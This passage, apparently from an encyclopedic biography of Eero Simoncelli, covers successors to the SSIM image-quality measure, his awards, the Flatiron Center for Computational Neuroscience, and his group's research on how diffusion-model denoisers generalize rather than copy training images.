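An SSIM score can depend on the software used to compute it. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* that popular public versions of SSIM differ in performance as well as speed.

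### Successors

Simoncelli told the NYU Center for Data Science that SSIM was still the most widely used method more than ten years later, "although we and others have developed solutions that are better!"

A later measure, Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), addresses SSIM's sensitivity to alignment. Two photographs of different parts of a lawn look much the same, but few of their pixels match, so SSIM rates the second as worse than a compressed copy of the first. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), with Simoncelli as senior author, presented DISTS in another paper titled *Image Quality Assessment*. DISTS passes the two images it compares through a neural network trained to recognize objects. The input image and five layers of the network together provide 1,475 feature maps, each showing how strongly one feature is present at each position.

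DISTS compares each pair of maps using two formulas modeled on SSIM's. The first compares the maps' averages, which capture texture regardless of where each blade of grass is. The second compares their patterns point by point. The team weighted these comparisons to match human ratings and to give a small distance between two patches of the same texture. They also checked that the 1,475 averages describe textures well by synthesizing new textures from them. These looked better than textures from Portilla and Simoncelli's 710-number model but worse than those from a network model with about 306,000 numbers.

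In a direct test, ten people ranked 15 altered versions of each of ten textures. The rank correlation with their judgments was 0.910 for DISTS and 0.307 for SSIM. The team built this small collection to expose the weakness that DISTS corrects, so the large gap is not surprising. On a separate collection of synthesized textures, the correlations were 0.923 for DISTS and 0.620 for SSIM. On ordinary damage, the advantage of DISTS over SSIM ranged from 0.954 against 0.948 on one standard collection to 0.830 against 0.727 on TID2013, and some older measures did better than DISTS. Unlike SSIM, DISTS does not map where the damage is.

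Simoncelli's newest measure uses no human ratings. In *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025), Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues derived it from a denoiser, a neural network that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. They add noise to two images, compare the denoiser's errors on each, and combine the results over many noise levels. The errors depend on which images are likely, so the distance reflects the network's learned prior. If the prior is Gaussian, the measure is Euclidean distance with each direction divided by its standard deviation, so a change of 3 along a direction with variance 9 counts as 1. In tests, the measure predicted human judgments at least as well as the best measures trained on ratings.

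### SSIM in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report SSIM routinely. *FDIR* (2026), on restoring compressed images, lists it beside PSNR, DISTS and other measures. But SSIM suits newer restoration methods less well, because these methods generate plausible detail instead of recovering the original pixels. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) shows examples in which the blurriest results score higher on PSNR and SSIM than sharper, more natural ones.

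SSIM is poor at catching details that a restoration program has made up. *HalluGen* (2025) reported that it missed 99 percent of such errors at a cutoff that produced no false alarms. At any cutoff, SSIM separated good and bad cases only about as well as chance, and DISTS was also near chance.

High-quality compression is another weak point. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) report in *JPEG AIC2026* that, in earlier studies, measures that work well for obvious damage did poorly when the differences were subtle. They applied 36 measures to 9,618 lightly compressed images and found that the measures disagreed substantially, most of all about compression by neural networks. They have not yet collected human ratings for these images, so the results do not show which measures are right.

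### The Engineering Emmy

Broadcasters used SSIM to check video quality and decide how far they could compress video for transmission, according to the Cockrell School of Engineering's *Texas Engineering Team Wins Emmy Award for Video Quality Tool* (2015). Simoncelli told the NYU Center for Data Science that he had "no idea it was even being used in this context" and was quite surprised to win the Emmy.

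On October 28, 2015, the Television Academy gave Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli one of that year's three Engineering Emmys for SSIM. The academy praised SSIM's simplicity and accuracy, and noted that it ran in real time on ordinary processors, while earlier models had needed special hardware. It also credited SSIM with "powerful neuroscience-based models of the human visual system". That description went further than Wang and colleagues had, since they claimed only that the brightness and contrast terms were qualitatively consistent with known properties of vision.

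The Television Academy gave the award, and its *Engineering, Science & Technology Emmy Award Recipients* lists SSIM and all four recipients under 2015. The academy adopted that longer name for the award in 2022. The Daily Texan mistakenly attributed the award to the National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences, a separate organization that gives the similarly titled Technology and Engineering Emmys. The Simons Foundation's *CCN Director Eero Simoncelli Elected to National Academy of Sciences* (2026) also incorrectly calls it a Technology and Engineering Emmy.

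### Other honors

Simoncelli's other honors come from both engineering and neuroscience. The early dates below are from Simoncelli's CV, which dates the Golden Brain Award to February 2017, although the Minerva Foundation lists it as its 2016 award. The reasons for the later honors are from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Society for Neuroscience (2024), Optica's *2026 Edgar D. Tillyer Award Winner* and the Simons Foundation.

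| Year | Body | Honor | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | National Science Foundation | CAREER award | Research and teaching in visual information processing |
| 1998 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Research fellowship | None listed |
| 2008 | IEEE, the engineering society | Fellow | None listed |
| 2008 | IEEE Signal Processing Society | Best Paper award | A 2003 paper on removing noise from images |
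| 2009 | IEEE Signal Processing Society | Best Paper award | The 2004 SSIM paper |
| 2016 | IEEE Signal Processing Society | Sustained Impact Paper award | The 2004 SSIM paper |
| 2016 | Minerva Foundation | Golden Brain Award | Contributions to visual neuroscience |
| 2019 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Member | Bringing engineering principles to the study of perception and the brain |
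| 2024 | Society for Neuroscience | Swartz Prize ($30,000) | Contributions to understanding how the nervous system represents what we see |
| 2026 | Optica, the optics society | Edgar D. Tillyer Award | Discoveries and mathematical tools in vision science and image processing |
| 2026 (April) | National Academy of Sciences | Member | "Distinguished and continuing achievements in original research", the wording for all new members |

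The Society for Neuroscience also cited Simoncelli's work on hearing. He developed an auditory version of the texture model for what he calls "sound textures", such as rain, swarms of insects or applause.

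## The Flatiron Institute: a new neuroscience center and research on diffusion models, since 2020

Each of the Flatiron Institute's centers applies computation to one branch of science. By 2017 the institute had centers for biology, astrophysics and quantum physics, and the Simons Foundation intended to add only one more. The foundation held workshops on several candidates, including neuroscience, but "none seemed quite right" to its chair, Jim Simons, according to Philanthropy New York's *Simons Foundation Announces Launch of the Center for Computational Mathematics* (2018). The directors of the three centers proposed mathematics. Simons was dubious at first but then decided that mathematicians would connect the other groups, and mathematics became the fourth center.

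Simons recalled in the Simons Foundation's *Eero Simoncelli Leads New Center for Computational Neuroscience* that some people at the institute were still disappointed neuroscience had lost. When space for a fifth center became available, the foundation searched for a director and chose Simoncelli, who accepted "after a certain amount of cajoling". He started in September 2020, and the foundation announced the Center for Computational Neuroscience (CCN) in January 2021.

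The scientists later moved into two renovated floors across the street from the institute and celebrated the opening on March 8, 2022. Simoncelli had worked closely with the architect on a layout that would encourage conversation. According to the Simons Foundation's *Center for Computational Neuroscience Celebrates Opening*, he called the "magnificent espresso machine" the core of the center.

### Groups, software and purpose

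The foundation planned for about 50 staff in 2021 and about 55 a year later. CCN began with two research groups. Simoncelli led one on computational vision. Dmitri Chklovskii led the other, which moved from the institute's biology center and tries to work out the algorithms that neural circuits carry out. By January 2025 there were two more groups, according to Simoncelli's slides *Center for Computational Neuroscience*. SueYeon Chung led one on "NeuroAI" and the geometry of data, and Alex Williams led one on the statistics of neural recordings.

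CCN also employs a software team of four, including Broderick, who worked on metamers. Its packages are Plenoptic, which uses models to design stimuli for experiments; Pynapple, which analyzes neural recordings in Python; and NeMoS, which fits models of neurons. The team sticks to mature methods and commits to maintaining them long term. It also runs workshops for users and developers.

In 2021, Simoncelli argued for the center on the grounds that experimenters could record many details from a living, working brain but lacked the theories and computational methods to make sense of them. He wanted CCN to work at a level between single neurons and behavior. He argued that a model with too much mechanism may explain a neuron but will struggle to explain what an animal does, while behavior alone is consistent with too many theories. Models should therefore be "somewhat constrained by implementation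 while still thinking about function and behavior". He also thought that theorists and experimenters needed to learn each other's language.

The foundation gave the center a second purpose, to use insights from neuroscience to improve and better understand machine learning, especially artificial neural networks. Chklovskii expected that discovering the brain's algorithms would help people build artificial intelligence and treat mental illness. In a later job notice, *Open Postdoc Positions*, Ong writes that models of the brain could inspire new engineered systems. Simoncelli discussed his own work in this area in a talk called "Learning the Distribution of Natural Images" at a Flatiron conference on AI and self-supervised learning (learning from data without labels), according to his Simons Foundation profile. He has pursued the same subject in much of his research since 2020, studying neural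 networks that remove noise.

### From a denoiser to an image generator

In 1996, Simoncelli and Adelson had removed noise with a prior that they wrote down as a formula. A neural network that learns to remove noise from example photographs also needs to know which images are likely, but nobody writes that knowledge down. An old statistical result shows how to get at it. If y is a clean image x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the estimate of x with the least average squared error is

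x̂(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y).

Here p(y) is the probability density of noisy images, and ∇ log p(y) is the slope of its logarithm, which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Each clean image x that could have produced y contributes a term (x − y)/σ², which points from y toward x. The slope is the average of these terms, weighted by how probable each clean image is given y. The same weighted average of x is the estimate x̂, so the slope equals (x̂ − y)/σ².

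The shrinkage rule for a Gaussian prior is a special case. If the clean values have variance 9 and the noise has variance 1, the noisy values have variance 10 and the slope at y is −y/10. The estimate is then y − y/10, or 0.9y, as before. Nobody knows p(y) for photographs, but a network trained to minimize squared error approximates x̂(y). Subtracting the network's input from its output and dividing by σ² therefore approximates the slope.

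In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues credit this relationship to the statisticians Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961). Simoncelli and Raphan generalized it in *Least squares estimation without priors or supervision* (2011).

Zahra Kadkhodaie, who was at NYU's Center for Data Science, and Simoncelli used the formula to generate images, in a paper they posted in 2020 and presented at a conference in 2021. Their program starts from random noise and repeats one small step:

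x_new = x + h·(f(x) − x) + γz,

where f is the denoiser, h is a small fraction and z is fresh noise. The step moves the image slightly uphill in probability and then adds back less noise than it removed. The fresh noise adds variety to the results. The program estimates how much noise remains from the size of the denoiser's correction, f(x) − x, and stops when little is left. With the settings that Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli used in their later work on faces, each step should reduce the noise by 0.1 percent, so going from a noise level of 1 to 0.05 takes about 3,000 steps.

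An image generator of this kind is called a diffusion model. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already introduced diffusion models in 2015, and Song and Ermon (2019) and Ho and colleagues (2020) developed the versions on which most later systems build. Those systems give the denoiser the expected noise level at each step, following a schedule fixed in advance. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli's denoiser is "blind", meaning that it estimates the noise level from the image. They also showed that the same procedure could repair images, by adjusting each step to bring the result closer to the known part of the image.

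Several years later, Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) explained why a blind denoiser is good enough. In *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, they proved that the method samples from approximately the right distribution if the images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The remaining directions then contain only noise, so the denoiser can estimate the noise level from their average size. In a toy example whose clean data varied in two dimensions, sampling failed when the data had only those two dimensions but worked when they had 500. The other 498 contained only noise, which is enough to determine its level to within about 3 percent.

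The same paper reported that with the usual method, the noise left in images of faces fell faster than the schedules predicted, so the network used the wrong noise level and the results lost detail. The blind version tracked the noise closely.

### When a network stops copying

It is puzzling that diffusion models produce anything new. The denoiser with the lowest possible error on a finite training set returns a weighted average of the training images, with weights proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the noisy image and σ² is the noise variance. If there are two training images, at squared distances of 10 and 12, a noise variance of 10 gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48, and the output is a blend. At a variance of 0.1, the nearer image has a weight of 0.99995. As the noise falls, such a model therefore ends up copying one training image. Researchers had found real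 diffusion models that copied training images.

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli studied the problem with Florentin Guth, a research fellow at CCN, and Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician at the Collège de France and the Flatiron Institute's mathematics center. They removed near-duplicates from a collection of face photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, and trained pairs of networks on the rest. The two networks in each pair had the same design but shared no training images. The training sets ranged from one image to 100,000, increasing tenfold at each step. The team then gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise and compared the images they generated.

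| Training images for each network | What the pair generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of images from each network's own set |
| 1,000 | Images similar to a training image, with distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new faces, unlike those in either set |

At 100,000 images, the networks also removed noise equally well from faces they had trained on and faces they had not. This is the usual test of whether a network has generalized, but the agreement between the networks is stronger evidence because it shows that the result hardly depends on which faces each network saw. The team found the same pattern with pictures of bedrooms and with a second, much smaller network. The agreement was not perfect. In one example, the two networks started from the same noise but diverged about halfway through and produced different faces.

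Agreement also does not prove that the networks are right, since two networks of the same design could share the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledged this, and took the quality of the faces as a sign, but not a guarantee, that the learned distribution is close to the true one.

### Geometry-adaptive harmonics

A hundred thousand examples are very few for learning a distribution over 6,400 pixels, so something in the networks must favor the right kind of solution. To find out what, the team measured how a trained denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. Near any given image, the denoiser behaves approximately like

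f(y) = λ₁⟨y, e₁⟩e₁ + λ₂⟨y, e₂⟩e₂ + …,

where each e is a pattern the size of the image, ⟨y, e⟩ measures how strongly y contains it, and λ is a fraction that is close to 1 for patterns the network keeps and close to 0 for those it discards. This is shrinkage again, as in 1996, but there the filters were the same for every image. Here the patterns change with the image. They look like ripples that run along the contours of a face and fill its smooth areas, and they become finer as λ falls. The team named them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

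They then tested the idea on artificial images for which the limits of denoising were already known mathematically. The first kind had smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Bandlets, which Mallat had helped to develop, are close to ideal for denoising these images. They are rippling patterns that follow contours, much like the patterns the network used. Theory gives the best possible rate at which the output improves as the input noise decreases. At one level of smoothness, for example, the output should improve by 0.8 decibels for each decibel less noise in the input. The networks came close to the theoretical rate at every level of smoothness tested.

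The same bias made denoising worse on other images. The team trained a network on 100,000 pictures of a single disk. The pictures differed only in the disk's position (two numbers), its size, and the brightness of the disk and the background. An ideal denoiser would keep five patterns, one for each way the picture can change, and remove the noise in all the others. The network kept those five, but it also kept ripples along the edge of the disk and across the background, which let extra noise through.

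In another test, the team scrambled the pixels of all the face images in the same way. A perfect denoiser would do just as well on these images, because it could unscramble each one, remove the noise and scramble it again. The network did much worse on the scrambled faces than on ordinary ones. Its design suits images in which neighboring pixels are related.

These failures are good evidence for the explanation, since a network that learned the best patterns for any data would not have failed this way. However, the paper does not define the patterns exactly in mathematical terms, and it only suggests where they come from. The ripples may come from convolution, which applies the same filters everywhere, and the adaptation to contours may come from the network's nonlinear steps.

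The paper won one of five Outstanding Paper awards at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The awards committee started from a pool of 44 papers and wrote that this one "covers a critical missing piece of our understanding of visual generative models" (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*).

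### Rival explanations

Two papers at a 2025 conference proposed that diffusion models create new images by combining small patches of training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out the best possible denoiser for a convolutional network that treats every position alike and computes each output pixel from only a neighborhood of the input. This denoiser pulls each patch toward a similar training patch, rather than pulling the whole picture toward one training image. The training patches may come from different images and different positions. The resulting patches fit together locally, but the picture as a whole can be new.

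Unlike the harmonic account, this theory predicts particular images. Without training a network, and with only the size of the neighborhood at each stage adjusted, it accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in a typical image from small networks on four standard collections. The figure fell to 77 percent for a network with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. The theory also explains that diffusion models sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs because distant parts of the picture are not coordinated in the late stages.

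In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues reached a similar view from experiments. They compared four networks of different designs, including transformers, with the denoiser that only copies. All four differed from it in much the same way, mainly at intermediate noise levels. In the network they examined most closely, half of an output pixel's sensitivity came from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels at low noise and 13 by 13 at high noise. They also built a denoiser that cleans patches separately and averages the overlaps, and it produced images structurally similar to the networks'.

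Patches may also help explain why Kadkhodaie's pairs of networks agreed, since two large sets of faces contain much the same small patches. But those networks had receptive fields 92 pixels wide, so the output at a pixel near the center could depend on the whole face. Any stronger dependence on nearby pixels there must be partly learned, not just a result of the receptive field's size.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) found that locality alone is not enough. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times internally, made new and fairly realistic faces. With a fourth shrinking step it mostly copied the training faces, and with only two it produced distorted ones. Reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry, even though the receptive field stayed the same.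 They concluded that a diffusion model succeeds only when the bias of its design closely matches the data. Kadkhodaie and her colleagues had made a similar argument using disks and scrambled faces.

Other researchers put more weight on training or the data. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that a network learns to make good images first and begins to copy its training images only later. The delay grows in proportion to the number of training images, so training on a large collection normally ends long before copying begins. In *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) showed that smoothing the slope of the log-probability, as training may do, spreads new samples along the surface on which the data lie instead of away from it. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion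 Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) traced much of the agreement between separately trained models to the averages and correlations that their training sets share. This makes the matching faces somewhat less surprising, though such simple statistics do not explain their fine detail.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it largely settled that the long delay before copying starts explains why large models do not copy their training data. But the delay alone does not seem to explain the face experiment. Kadkhodaie and her colleagues report training for 1,000 passes through the data, so the network with 100,000 images trained for about 100 times as many steps as the one with 1,000. If the delay grows in proportion to the size of the training set, both networks should have been equally close to copying. Bonnaire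 and his colleagues allow for this, since in their account a network's design can prevent copying by itself once the training set is large enough.

Marion and Wu also point out that avoiding copies isn't enough, because a model that produced pure noise would never copy either. They think researchers should now ask what a network learns before it starts to copy. The work on harmonic patterns is one attempt to answer that question.

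### Later work on learned priors

Simoncelli's group has since studied how a denoiser represents images. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network on about 1.2 million small, unlabeled photographs. They summarized each photograph by the average activity of the 512 channels in the network's middle layers. Some channels responded to most photographs, while others responded to more specific content, such as dog faces or a bird on a branch. Photographs with similar summaries looked alike but often showed different objects. Dogs fell into groups by pose rather than breed, and one group contained various sea creatures against blue water. The network had learned something closer to the gist of a scene than to object categories, which suggests that categories are not the most useful information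 for removing noise.

A more practical limitation of a denoiser as a prior is that it gives the slope of the log-probability but not its value, so it cannot easily show which of two very different images is more likely. In 2025, Guth and colleagues addressed this with a network that computes the log-probability itself. They trained it to have the right slope with respect to both the image and the noise level. At very high noise, images are almost pure Gaussian noise, whose probability is known, and this fixes the value at every lower noise level.

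In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues worked with Guth and Simoncelli to extend the method to noise that differs between pixels or between coarse and fine detail. The extended method treats a missing region as a set of pixels with extremely heavy noise, and blur as heavy noise in the fine detail. One network can therefore fill gaps and sharpen blurred pictures, whereas some earlier methods needed a separate network for each kind of damage. It can also compare probabilities to estimate what kind of damage an image has. In tests on small images, it matched or outperformed established methods.

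Portilla and Simoncelli had chosen the statistics in their texture model by hand. In the most recent of these papers, *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) learned the statistics from photographs. They cut the photographs into patches, used the steerable pyramid to select the million most uniform, and trained two networks together. One computes 512 statistics from a noisy texture, and the other computes a weight for each statistic from the clean texture. The weighted sum gives the log-probability of the noisy texture, up to a constant, and training adjusts both networks so that the gradient of this sum removes the noise. The first network therefore learns the statistics that help most in telling texture from noise.

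The new textures looked as good as or better than those from the leading earlier model, which uses 176,640 statistics from a network trained to recognize objects. For most uniform textures, the new model also scored better on DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two images look to people. When Zhao and Simoncelli set the statistics halfway between those of two textures, the older model usually produced a patchwork of both, while theirs produced a single texture with intermediate features. They could generate images by diffusion or, as in 2000, by matching statistics, which generally gave better results.
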